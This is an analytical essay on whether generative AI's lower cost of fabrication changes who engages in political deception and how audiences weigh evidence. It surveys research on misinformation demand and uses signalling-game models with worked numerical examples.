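# Whether cheaper fabrication changes the equilibrium of political deception

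## What does it mean to say that cheap fabrication only speeds deception up?

Political deception means deliberately trying to make voters, officials or opponents believe something false for political advantage. Forged documents, doctored photographs and invented news stories are among its oldest tools, and making a good one used to take skill, equipment or money. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has nearly eliminated those requirements. Some researchers think this only lets the same people tell the same lies a little faster. Others think that a large enough drop in the requirements changes who lies, how audiences read evidence, and what an honest person must do to be believed.

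### What a lie costs

A campaign worker who wants to ruin a rival a week before an election might forge a letter in which the rival promises favours to a foreign government, and get a newspaper to print it. This scheme has three costs. The fabrication cost is what it takes to make a false item that passes as real, which here means headed paper, a good signature and someone who knows how the rival writes. The distribution cost is what it takes to put an item, true or false, before an audience, which here means buying the page or persuading an editor. The exposure cost is the deceiver's expected loss from being found out, in reputation, votes, money or legal penalties, so it depends on the chance of discovery as well as the punishment.

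Some invented figures show why the separation matters. If the forgery costs $500, the newspaper page $5,000, and the expected loss from exposure is $50,000, free forgery cuts the total by less than one percent and hardly changes the campaign worker's decision. But for an anonymous stranger who can post the letter online for free and has no name to lose, the $500 was the entire cost. A fall in fabrication cost can therefore be trivial for one deceiver and decisive for another, and a good part of the disagreement is about which of the two is more typical. Forged documents like the letter are still in use. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that a Russian operation in Latin America used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to produce fake leaked documents.

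The cost of forgery explains only the sender's side. The newspaper's readers did not see who wrote the letter, so they infer from the rival's signature that it is real. The signature is a signal, which is something a sender shows or does from which an audience infers what it cannot observe. How much readers should trust signatures depends on how many people forge them, which in turn depends on how much readers trust them. In an equilibrium, the senders' choices about lying and the audience's choices about believing are each the best response to the other. While forgery is expensive and rare, it makes sense for readers to believe most letters and for most would-be forgers not to forge.

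Suppose forging letters becomes free and many more people try it. Readers who still believed every letter would often be wrong, so they would do better to believe letters less. Recalibration is this change in how much an audience believes a kind of evidence after it becomes easier to fake. It also hurts people with genuine letters, who now need another way to convince readers. Signalling theory can be used to predict when these reactions should occur, but we need evidence to tell whether they do occur in politics.

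### The acceleration claim

According to the acceleration claim, cheaper fabrication leads to more or faster deception of the same kind but mostly leaves the equilibrium unchanged, meaning that it does not alter who lies or what audiences infer. The claim can hold even if lying increases a great deal.

People who investigate deceptive accounts make a similar claim. In October 2025 Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, described what banned accounts had been doing as "new tools to do the same old job", in Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes hackers, scammers and propagandists fitting AI into their existing routines. A year later the company reached much the same conclusion, quoted by Antoniuk, that the Russian operation and an Iranian one "closely resembled complex influence operations of the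 pre-AI age". This is good evidence about the habits of established operators but weaker evidence for the acceleration claim as a whole, because investigators who study banned accounts see the senders and not the audiences, and because they are most likely to recognise old methods in operators who already used them.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make a more complete case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, starting from the audience. They argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume.

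1. Extra misinformation spreads further only if there was too little of it before, or if people wanted falsehoods that they could not find.
2. There was no shortage. Inventing a story already cost very little, and large numbers of false posts sit online unnoticed.
3. There is little unmet demand either. What matters to a willing reader is the broad narrative that a falsehood supports, so almost any falsehood on the right side will do.
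4. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation. A small and very active group consumes most of it, and its members have the same access as everyone else. They differ in being strong partisans or in distrusting institutions.
5. Attention is finite. New fakes compete with the old ones, and with everything else, for the same eyes.

A jump in supply should therefore increase the spread of misinformation only slightly. The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which the authors support by comparing countries. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries, as one would expect if demand determined their spread.

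Simon, Altay and Mercier answer the objection that AI makes fakes better as well as more numerous by arguing that Photoshop gave deceivers convincing images long ago, and many never bothered with them. They also estimate that, because people see reliable news so much more often than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

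Others reach similar conclusions. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They stress that AI cuts the cost of creating misinformation but not of distributing it, and argue that successful operations address people who already agree with the message and do not need a polished fake. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (2025), arguing that sharing a political item is a way to show which team one is on, and that its truth is secondary or even irrelevant. If Schneier is right, faking the item more cheaply does not change its use as a signal of loyalty. Nimmo had already made the point about distribution, telling Michigan Public (2024) that content struggles unless the operator can also get it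 in front of people in a credible way.

The most developed version of this argument is Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They break the fear about quantity into three premises: that AI helps produce false content more than reliable content, that the false content reaches people and holds their attention, and that it then persuades them. They grant the first for the sake of argument, and elsewhere in the essay they give a reason for it: fabricators have little to lose from being caught, so cheap high-quality production helps them more than it helps a newsroom. They dispute the other two. The risk of being caught matters here because most people get political news from a few familiar sources, and most of those sources would be ruined if they were caught using AI to mislead. A shaky smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a crisp one from an ordinary user,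 since people trust the BBC to have checked it.

This last point makes the acceleration claim hard to dismiss. If audiences have always judged a video mainly by its source rather than by how it looks, perfect fakes need not change what they infer.

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, suggests more gloomily that deepfakes have not upset elections because politics in many countries is already so full of spin and lies that they cannot make it much worse. Technical weakness cannot be the explanation, since convincing audio fakes already exist. In 2019, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone and extracted $243,000 from a British energy company. If this is right, a more truthful politics would be more vulnerable to deepfakes, so the acceleration claim describes present conditions and could easily stop being true.

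### Where the demand argument stops short

The demand-side argument is mostly about how far falsehoods spread and whether they change votes. It is strong on those questions, at least for rich democracies with competitive media, where Simon, Altay and Mercier say most of their evidence comes from. But the acceleration claim also covers what audiences infer from evidence, and its best defenders concede that this could change. Simon and Altay think it possible that people will grow more distrustful of new information online and rely even more on sources they consider authoritative. They do not regard this as a disaster, and it may not be one, but it would still be recalibration. One can therefore accept that AI has not swung a major election and still reject the acceleration claim.

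The premise that faking was already cheap also needs qualifying. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making any of the deceptive items in their set without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. That is a trivial sum for a party or a foreign ministry, but it may be enough to deter a teenager or an angry volunteer. A commenter under Schneier's post also objected that money is a poor measure of ease, since effort, speed and skill count too. Finite attention limits the total effect of a flood of fakes more than it limits the effect of one well-timed forgery, which has to be noticed only once.

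Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, dispute the focus on production and distribution altogether. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists, officials, political consultants and influencers. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. The consequences of exposure seriously constrained these creators, and cheaper forgery does not remove that constraint. But a foreign operator working under a false name has much less to fear from clients and courts than a consultant in Delhi does. If fear of exposure holds most domestic actors back, cheap fabrication should favour those beyond the reach of local law and reputation, which could change who does the lying even if the total amount of lying stays the same.

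### The opposing view

Critics of the acceleration claim accept that deception is old. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, agrees that fraud, propaganda and defamation long predate AI, but argues that their economics have changed. A deceiver can now use a prompt to do work that once needed a video editor or a voice actor. As a result, more people can deceive capably, and each can keep trying new versions until one looks right to the intended audience.

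Ferrara also argues that courts, banks, newsrooms and election offices built their routines around proofs that were "costly to fabricate and therefore informative", such as a familiar voice or plausible paperwork. Once anyone can produce these proofs, they no longer separate the honest from the dishonest, and audiences may rationally discount digital evidence in general. Liars can then escape blame by calling real evidence fake, a gain known as the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that this tactic does not depend on AI, since Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before the current tools existed. They think partisanship and prior trust decide whether such denials work.

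Ferrara's mechanism is clear, but there is less evidence for it in politics. Ferrara chose the cases to illustrate different mechanisms, not to measure how common they are. One of the most vivid is a fraud in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues. A fraudster needs to fool only one person with access to an account, while a propagandist usually has to reach and influence many people, most of whom are barely paying attention. The limits that Simon, Altay and Mercier describe therefore apply much more strongly to propaganda than to fraud.

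### Three tests

The two views predict different answers to three questions. A clear yes to any of them counts against the acceleration claim, at least for the actors or the kind of evidence that question covers.

1. Do different actors find lying worthwhile? The thing to look for is people who did not fabricate before and who do so now because it has become cheap. An established propaganda office that triples its output does not count, and neither does a habitual liar who swaps Photoshop for an image generator.
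2. Does the same evidence now persuade more or less? The comparison has to hold the item fixed. If a genuine photograph convinces fewer people once they know how easily anyone could have faked it, the audience has recalibrated. A new fake that fools more people than an older, cruder one is a different item, and by itself it tells us little about how audiences read photographs.
3. Do honest speakers switch to other signals? Someone with a genuine letter might once have simply printed it. If that person now has to bring a witness, or attach a provenance record (a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited), then cheap fabrication has imposed a cost on honesty, even if nobody ever believes a forgery.

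A rise in the number of fakes does not by itself meet any of these tests. The number could rise a thousandfold while the same people made the fakes and a letter or a photograph counted for as much as evidence as it did before.

The tests are hard to apply to history because most of the well-known drops in the cost of communication were in distribution. A printing press copies genuine and forged letters equally well, but it doesn't make a signature easier to forge. Broadcasting and online publishing also made it easier to reach people more than they made it easier to forge things, and anonymous publication could at the same time reduce what liars risked if exposed. These episodes are therefore only indirect evidence about the acceleration claim, and some outcomes would be more informative than others. If the main constraint on deception is reaching people, as the demand-side argument holds,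 cheaper distribution should disturb an equilibrium more than cheaper fabrication does. Evidence that cheap printing left liars and readers much as they were would therefore strongly support the acceleration claim, while evidence that it changed both would leave open whether cheap forgery could have done the same.

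## What does signalling theory predict when faking evidence becomes cheap?

A signature on a letter persuades readers because most people who want to fake one cannot do it well. Economists have studied this kind of inference for about fifty years, mostly with job applicants in mind. Their models are useful here because they distinguish how hard a piece of evidence is to produce from how much harder it is for a liar to produce than for an honest person.

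### Signals that cost liars more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are. Some are worth 1 to the employer and the rest 2. All can buy education, which in this example does not affect their productivity. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because the latter find studying easier.

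Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would have to spend y to earn the extra 1, so they skip the education if y is above 1. More productive applicants spend only y/2, so they get it if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly and confirms the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive.

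A job market can have a separating equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest senders act differently and the audience can tell them apart. Education works here as a costly signal, which is informative because it is harder or more expensive for a liar to produce than for an honest sender. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) points out that the apparent waste makes such a signal credible. The same job market also has pooling equilibria, in which everyone buys the same amount of education (possibly none) and the employer learns nothing from it.

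If the price of education halves for everybody, the requirement has to lie between 2 and 4. The productive applicants buy twice as much for the same total spending, and the employer learns as much as before. But if the price halves only for the less productive applicants, both groups pay 0.5 a unit and no requirement works, since any amount worth buying for one group is worth buying for the other. A signal therefore stops working when its cost falls for liars relative to honest people, whereas a general fall in costs only raises the amount required.

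Recent models of AI in the job market produce both outcomes. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren 2026), workers can buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. A separating equilibrium survives, but purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones must meet, and unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they did before it existed. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari 2026) assumes that AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. Both kinds may then submit the same work, or some weaker applicants may match the stronger ones' work while others give up. Stronger applicants can also offer evidence that AI is less able to replace, such as a supervised work trial.

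Political evidence is a more fragile signal than education in one respect. When education becomes cheaper, students can respond by getting more of it, but a whistleblower with a genuine letter cannot make it more genuine. Spence noticed that education could have the same problem, since no requirement in the example would separate the applicants if education came only in amounts of one unit or three. Genuine evidence also usually costs its holder little to show, so the difference in cost between honest and dishonest accusers comes almost entirely from the cost of forgery.

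Spence also distinguished signals from indices, which are visible traits that a person cannot change, such as age. In a footnote he added that some changeable traits work like indices because nobody would gain enough from changing them. His example was owning a house when applying for a loan. Nobody buys a house just to impress a lender, so the lender can take ownership at face value. Evidence that could be forged, but not profitably, is reliable for the same reason, and it can abruptly become unreliable once forgery is profitable.

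### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can inform an audience whose interests are close enough to the speaker's. In their model, the speaker knows the exact value of some number but in effect reports only the range it falls in.

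Suppose a mayor knows how badly a flood damaged a town, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The government wants to send relief equal to the damage, and the mayor wants 0.1 more than that. Exact reports cannot work, because if the government believed them, a mayor with damage of 0.32 would report 0.42. But the mayor can credibly report whether the damage is above or below 0.3. The government then sends the average of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A mayor whose damage is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Mayors with less damage prefer the smaller amount and mayors with more prefer the larger one, so nobody gains by lying. If mayors want 0.25 or more above the true damage, the government can't learn even this much from their reports.

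Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that if the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is, every equilibrium of cheap talk is uninformative. This applies to political accusations, because someone who wants voters to think a rival is corrupt generally wants it whether or not the rival is. In theory, a bare accusation should then change nobody's mind, and the accuser needs evidence that would have been hard to fabricate.

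### When lying has a price

Most lies are possible but costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's setting, and this cost rises disproportionately with the size of the lie. A parameter k scales the cost. At k = 0 the model reduces to cheap talk, and as k grows without limit the speaker ends up telling the truth. Kartik's examples of lying costs include penalties after an audit and the effort of falsifying records, so k covers both exposure and fabrication costs, and AI directly lowers only the fabrication cost.

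In Kartik's equilibrium nearly everybody exaggerates, but this does not systematically fool the audience. Speakers with different low values make different inflated claims, so the audience can work out the true value from each claim. These speakers cannot stop inflating, because an audience that expects inflation would read an honest claim as an exaggeration by someone with a lower value. Claims have a maximum, however, so speakers with high values run out of room to exaggerate, and those above some cutoff all claim the maximum. The audience can then respond only to their average value, although when the conflict of interest is small these speakers can still sort themselves into rough ranges, as they would with cheap talk.

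To see what happens when lying gets easier, suppose the mayors want 0.5 more than the damage warrants. At k = 1, Kartik's formulas give a cutoff of about 0.39. A mayor with damage of 0.2 claims about 0.53, and the government, which expects the exaggeration, sends 0.2. Every mayor with damage above the cutoff claims total destruction and receives about 0.70, including the mayor whose town really is destroyed.

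| Cost of lying (k) | Mayors who reveal their true damage | Relief for a town in ruins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | those below 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 1 | those below 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | those below 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 or less | none | 0.50 |

As the cost of lying, k, falls, the government gradually learns less from the mayors' claims, and the town with the most damage gets less at each step. By k = 0.25, every mayor claims the maximum and the government learns nothing, even though lying still costs something. Further falls in k therefore make no difference. If the mayors had wanted less than 0.25 above the true damage, their claims would have conveyed some information even at k = 0.

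The collapse depends on claims having an upper limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) studied speakers whose claims have no such limit and found that full separation can survive at any positive cost of lying, because the speakers can always exaggerate further. The same contrast exists between education, which students can buy more of, and a letter, which is either convincing or not. A forgery reaches its upper limit when experts cannot distinguish it from the real thing.

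### A worked example

Many political accusations are simpler than the mayor's report because the accuser either produces evidence or does not. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose genuine evidence exists for a share p of accusations, and the accuser can show it at no cost. Where none exists, the accuser can forge it at cost c or drop the accusation. The accuser gains B if the audience believes the evidence. The audience cannot tell forged evidence from genuine, and believes it only if the probability that it is genuine is at least t. Let B = 10 and t = 0.5, so the audience believes evidence only if it is at least as likely to be genuine as forged.

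When accusations are fairly implausible (p = 0.2) and forgery is expensive (c = 12), a forger would lose 2 even if everyone believed the forgery, so nobody forges. All the evidence presented is genuine, and the audience believes it.

Suppose c falls to 8. If the audience still believed everything, each forger would make a profit of 2, so every accuser without evidence would forge. Out of 100 accusations, 20 would then come with genuine evidence and 80 with forgeries, so the audience should stop believing. But if the audience believed nothing, nobody would forge at a cost of 8, only genuine evidence would remain, and the audience should start believing again. In the only equilibrium, some accusers forge and the audience believes some of the time, which requires both sides to be indifferent between their two options.

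For the audience, let f be the share of accusers without evidence who forge. Genuine items then make up p of all accusations and forged items make up (1 − p)f, so the chance that an item is genuine is p / (p + (1 − p)f). The audience is indifferent when this equals t. Solving for f gives:

f = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.8) = 25%

For the accusers, let r be the probability that the audience believes an item, which one can also think of as the share of readers who believe it. Forging brings in rB on average and costs c, so accusers are indifferent when rB = c, which gives:

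r = c / B = 80% at c = 8, and 10% at c = 1

In this model, cheaper forgery does not lead to more forgery, because each side's behaviour has to keep the other side undecided. The formula for the forging rate therefore does not include the cost of forging, and the formula for belief does not include the audience's standard of proof. If readers believed more often than c/B, forging would be worthwhile, forgeries would come to outnumber genuine items, and readers would believe less often until forging was no longer worthwhile. Real audiences do not solve equations, so this equilibrium is best understood as where repeated disappointment would eventually lead them.

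When accusations are more plausible, with p = 0.6, 60% of the items are genuine even if every accuser without evidence forges. That is above the audience's standard, so the audience believes everything, and everyone without evidence forges when c is below 10.

| Out of 100 accusations | Genuine items shown | Forgeries shown | Genuine items believed | Forgeries believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, c = 12 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
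| p = 0.2, c = 8 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| p = 0.2, c = 1 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| p = 0.6, c = 12 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| p = 0.6, c = 8 or c = 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

### Where the threshold lies

In this example, a fall in the cost of forging from 1,000 to 12 changes nothing, although forgery becomes more than eighty times cheaper, while a further fall to 8 changes who lies and how much the evidence is worth. A fall matters only if it takes the cost below what the lie would gain, which depends on the stakes. If a forgery that used to cost a few hundred dollars becomes free, that crosses no threshold in a presidential race but may cross one in a school board race.

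The threshold also applies to the liar's total cost. If a forger expects to lose 15 from exposure, forging is not worthwhile even when c is zero. The campaign worker with $50,000 at stake is in this position.

Once the cost of forgery is below the threshold, further drops mostly hurt honest accusers when the accusation is implausible. As c falls from 8 to 1, the number of forgeries stays at 20 and the number that succeed falls from 16 to 2, but the audience also ends up rejecting 18 of the 20 genuine items. An honest accuser's expected gain is rB, which equals c, the cost of faking the same evidence.

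Honest accusers should therefore look for other signals as c falls. At c = 1, someone with a genuine document expects to gain 1 by publishing it and would give up as much as 9 for a witness who could convince everyone. At c = 12, the same person would give up nothing for the witness, because the document is enough to convince people. Vaccari's strong applicants turn to supervised trials for much the same reason.

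As c falls, the audience loses the full value of the evidence in a single step. If believing a true accusation is worth +1 to the audience and believing a false one is worth −1, the evidence is worth 20 at c = 12. At c = 8 the audience believes 16 true accusations and 16 false ones, for a total of zero, the same as if it had ignored them all. The total is still zero at c = 1.

When accusations are plausible, people believe all the evidence at every value of c, so a survey asking whether they believed it would find no change. But at c = 12 evidence proves the accusation, while below c = 10 every accuser has evidence, so the audience learns nothing from it (a pooling equilibrium). Unchanged belief therefore doesn't show that evidence still helps people distinguish true accusations from false ones.

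The number of fakes is just as unreliable a guide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how credible a recording is from the share of recordings that are fake. It takes that share as given, though it acknowledges that campaigns and platforms choose it. Under that assumption, trust falls only if fakes become more common or harder to detect. If forgers can respond to the audience, trust can fall from 80% to 10% while the share of fakes stays at one half.

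*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) contains an example with the same structure. A professor decides whether to write a strong recommendation for a student who may be strong or only typical. AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1. Typical students still get strong letters half the time, but the chance that such a letter gets a student hired falls from two-thirds to one-sixth. The professor's expected payoff also falls, from 4/3 to 1/3. The professor would do better by credibly promising not to use AI, but has no way to make such a promise.

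### When some people can lie more cheaply than others

The sudden jump at c = 10 comes from giving every forger the same cost. Suppose instead that costs among accusers without evidence are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum, with p still at 0.2. As long as the audience believes all the evidence, anyone with a cost below 10 forges. That is 5% of these accusers if the maximum is 200 and 10% if it is 100. At 10%, 71% of the evidence shown is still genuine, so the audience still believes all of it. When the maximum falls to 40, the forging rate reaches 25%, the highest rate at which the audience will believe everything. If the maximum falls further, the forging rate stays at 25% and the audience believes less of the evidence, 50% of it when the maximum is 20 and 10% when it is 4.

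The change is now gradual instead of sudden. Forgery spreads first while trust holds steady, and trust falls only later. In the first stage, the additional fakes come from people who did not forge before, and the evidence is already becoming less informative. An observer at that stage would see more fakes and no loss of trust, and could mistake this for what the acceleration claim describes.

New tools do not help all deceivers equally, and Ferrara and others expect AI to help the unskilled most. Suppose that of the 80 accusers without evidence, 10 are professionals whose cost of forging is 2 and 70 are amateurs whose cost is 12. All the professionals forge and none of the amateurs do, so two-thirds of the evidence is genuine and the audience believes it. Now a new tool cuts the amateurs' cost to 4 but leaves the professionals' cost unchanged. Ten amateurs start forging, which brings the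 total to the 20 forgeries that leave the audience undecided, and the audience now believes evidence only 40% of the time.

The professionals still forge in the same way and at the same rate as before, though each one's average profit has fallen from 8 to 2. An investigator who watched only the professionals would correctly report that their behaviour had not changed, but would miss that the number of forgeries has doubled and that honest accusers have lost most of their credibility.

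A signal can also end up measuring skill at manipulation. Cetemen and Ozdenoren describe an earlier model by Frankel and Kartik in which senders differ in how well they can game a signal. As manipulation gets easier, the audience learns more from the signal about that skill and less about the quality it wanted to know.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that no readers are gullible. Suppose instead that 30% believe anything they see. While forging costs more than 3, the other readers can offset this by believing less. Below 3, fooling the gullible readers is enough to make forging worthwhile. All 80 accusers without evidence then forge, so an item has only a one in five chance of being genuine, and the careful readers stop believing evidence altogether. Gullibility thus creates a second threshold, at which the forging rate jumps again.

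The example also assumes that evidence reaches its audience undistorted and that only accusers and readers react. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2015) found in *Equilibrium Persuasion* that when noise blurs the evidence behind a yes-or-no decision, costly manipulation more often gets senders the decision they want. Candidates may also react. Vaccari (2021) found in *Influential News and Policy-making* that when candidates choose their policies with media coverage in mind, making misreporting more costly can lead to more of it.

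So far the audience has had no way to check evidence. If it has a detector that catches half of all forgeries and never flags a genuine item, forging is worthwhile only when its cost, c, is below 5, so the detector protects evidence over a wider range of costs. Below that threshold its effects are mixed. At c = 4, the audience believes 80% of the evidence that passes the check, up from 40% without the detector. But half of the accusers without evidence now forge it, up from a quarter, because the detector removes enough fakes for the audience to tolerate more attempts. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) presents a different model in which deceivers sometimes benefit from an accurate detector.

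Repeated play probably matters more in politics than any of these. The accusers in the example appear only once and have no reputation to protect. Spence noted that someone who expects to be in a market repeatedly has a reason to report accurately now so that they are believed later. He confined his model to job seekers because they appear too rarely for this to work. A newspaper, by contrast, publishes repeatedly. If it expects to lose 15 from a forgery, it will not forge, however cheap forging becomes, and readers can believe a video it publishes while doubting the identical file from a stranger. Cheap fabrication then leads readers to base their trust on the source instead of the item. This fits Simon and Altay's point about the BBC, but it does not help an honest stranger be believed.

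Finally, the result for plausible accusations depends entirely on each liar forging only once. With p = 0.6 there were 60 genuine items and at most 40 forgeries, so the audience could safely believe everything. If the same 40 liars could each make ten separate accusations, there would be up to 400 forgeries, and an audience that saw all 400 would find only 13% of the evidence genuine. It would no longer believe everything, and belief would fall to c/B, as it did for the implausible accusations. Limited attention does not prevent this, because a reader with time for only ten items still sees the same mixture of genuine and forged evidence, unless someone with a reputation to lose has chosen the ten.

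## When does cheaper manipulation leave citizens worse off in political models?

The accuser in the forging example needed a single item to look real, but governments and politicians can distort information more broadly, for example by pressuring a statistics office or flooding social media. Political economists usually model this as an amount of distortion that has a cost. That cost combines fabrication, distribution and exposure, so their results apply to cheap fabrication only where fabrication is a large part of the total.

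### Confusing citizens who expect it

In *Creating Confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2018), a politician knows the state of the world and wants to stop citizens from acting on it correctly. Each citizen sees a slightly different noisy signal, which the politician can distort at a cost. The citizens are rational and take the politician's motives into account. In the unique equilibrium, their beliefs are right on average but noisier than they would be without the manipulation.

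It may seem odd that people who see the distortion coming still suffer from it. A small version of the model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the economy's performance is a number centred on 0, and citizens start with an uncertainty (variance) of 1 about it. Their signals are s times as precise as what they already know. The politician gains the citizens' average squared error and pays c times the square of the distortion. If citizens put weight w on their signals, the politician's best response is to mute the news, good or bad, by a share d:

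d = w(1 − w) / (c − w²)

Citizens who expect this choose

w = (1 − d)s / ((1 − d)²s + 1)

and their remaining uncertainty is 1 / (1 + (1 − d)²s). They know d, so they can scale the muted signal back up, but this scales up the noise too.

Edmond and Lu treat social media as both improving citizens' information and making distortion cheaper. The first row below shows the world before social media, and the other rows show possible worlds after it.

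| Signal precision (s) | Cost of distortion (c) | Share of news muted (d) | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 53% |
| 4 | 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 24% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 72% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 94% |

Citizens gain from social media as long as the cost of manipulation, c, stays above a critical value, which here is just below 1. A fall in c from 5 to 2 barely affects them, but a fall from 1 to 0.9 leaves them worse off than they would be without social media. If citizens took signals at face value, a distortion would produce an error equal to its square, at a cost of c times that square. The manipulator would never gain from distorting signals when c is above 1, but would always gain when c is below 1, and would gain more from larger distortions, so citizens can't then take the signals at face value.

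At c = 0.5, distortion is so cheap that more precise signals leave citizens more uncertain. They would have 86% of their uncertainty left with the old signals (s = 1), but have 94% left with the more precise ones. Citizens rely more on precise signals, which makes those signals more worth distorting.

The acceleration claim is therefore roughly right in the upper rows and badly wrong in the lower ones. But the claim that citizens lose only after a large fall in cost depends on their information improving too. A tool that only made distortion cheaper would move citizens down the last five rows, leaving them worse off at each step.

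### When the politician would rather not be able to lie

Edmond and Lu's working paper also finds that manipulation backfires if its cost does not fall too far and citizens are well coordinated. In that case, the politician would prefer to be unable to manipulate. The abstract of the journal version, *Creating confusion* (2021), includes the threshold but not the backfire result, though the small version above reproduces it.

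Suppose citizens care mostly about acting alike, with nine-tenths of the weight on matching each other and one-tenth on matching the truth, and their signals are very precise (s = 40). Without manipulation, their average error would be 0.056. At c = 2, manipulation raises the error to 0.074, but the distortion costs the politician 0.020, leaving him slightly worse off than if he couldn't manipulate. In the independent case in the table, distortion with the same cost raised the error by 0.036, so it was worthwhile. Much of that gain came from citizens amplifying the noise in their own signals, which spread their actions apart. This effect is very small when citizens have precise signals and want to act alike.

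The politician would not gain by simply reporting honestly. If citizens still corrected for muting, their beliefs would be closer to the truth, and the politician's payoff would fall to 0.041. Only a visible commitment helps, such as handing the statistics to an office that the politician does not control. At c = 0.5, the politician no longer has an incentive to commit, because manipulation then yields a net payoff of about 0.51.

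*Creating confusion* also considers citizens who get their news from journalists, and citizens who start from different beliefs.

### Lies that listeners can subtract

Confusion works because citizens cannot correct for it. They can correct for ordinary exaggeration more easily when claims have no upper limit, as in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani 2007). If a speaker wants the listener's response to be b higher than the truth warrants, and the penalty for a lie is k times the square of its size, the speaker exaggerates by about b/k. With b = 2, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the exaggeration from 2 to 4. The listener then subtracts 4 instead of 2 and still learns the exact truth.

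This model comes closer to the acceleration claim than any other political model here. The same people lie, but they lie more, and nobody ends up knowing less about the world. The speaker is worse off because total spending on lying rises from 4 to 8. Listeners now take a claim of 10 to mean 6 instead of 8, so a newcomer who told the truth would do worse than before.

The result changes if some listeners are credulous and take claims literally. Suppose the speaker faces one listener, who is credulous with probability q. Combining Kartik and colleagues' two cases, credulity and costly lying, gives an exaggeration of b/(q + k). With b = 2 and q = 10%, the speaker exaggerates by 4 when k is 0.4 and by 20 when lying is free (k = 0). A sophisticated listener recovers the truth in both cases, but a credulous one is wrong by the full exaggeration. The cost of lying therefore protects the listeners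 who can't correct for exaggeration themselves.

A speaker who addresses a crowd, lies for free and cares only about its average response exaggerates more when fewer listeners are credulous. If half the crowd is credulous, the speaker exaggerates by 4, and if only a tenth is, by 20. The average response is 2 too high either way. Teaching four out of five credulous people to discount claims leaves the average distortion unchanged but concentrates it on those who remain credulous. With only one listener, the speaker exaggerates even if that listener is not credulous, as long as the speaker believes they might be.

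Manipulation can also lead voters to choose worse candidates and push their political attitudes further apart. This happens in *On the Impact of Information Manipulation in Democratic Elections*, where Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel model candidates who manipulate public signals about themselves while some voters naively ignore the manipulation. Educating voters may reduce one of these problems but worsen the other.

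More lies do not necessarily mean more harm, though. In Vaccari's model, raising the cost of misreporting can lead to more of it, and low costs lead to full revelation. Yet raising the cost never harms the voter, so lowering it never helps. Raising it slightly may just waste public money.

### Acting as if one believed

Credulous citizens can also change what everyone else does. In *Propaganda and credulity* (Little 2017), a government inflates a public signal of its performance, and citizens then decide how strongly to support it. They want their support to match both the government's true performance and other citizens' support. Credulous citizens think the signal is honest. The others know it is inflated, but they also know that the credulous will respond to it.

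If the credulous make up a share q of the population and citizens put weight m on conformity, informed citizens respond to a share of each exaggeration equal to

mq / (1 − m(1 − q))

With one citizen in ten credulous, this is 9% when m = 0.5, 47% when m = 0.9 and 91% when m = 0.99. At m = 0.99, almost everyone acts as if the propaganda were true, although nine-tenths of citizens know it is false. The informed cannot draw the credulous toward the truth, because the credulous do not know there is anything to correct.

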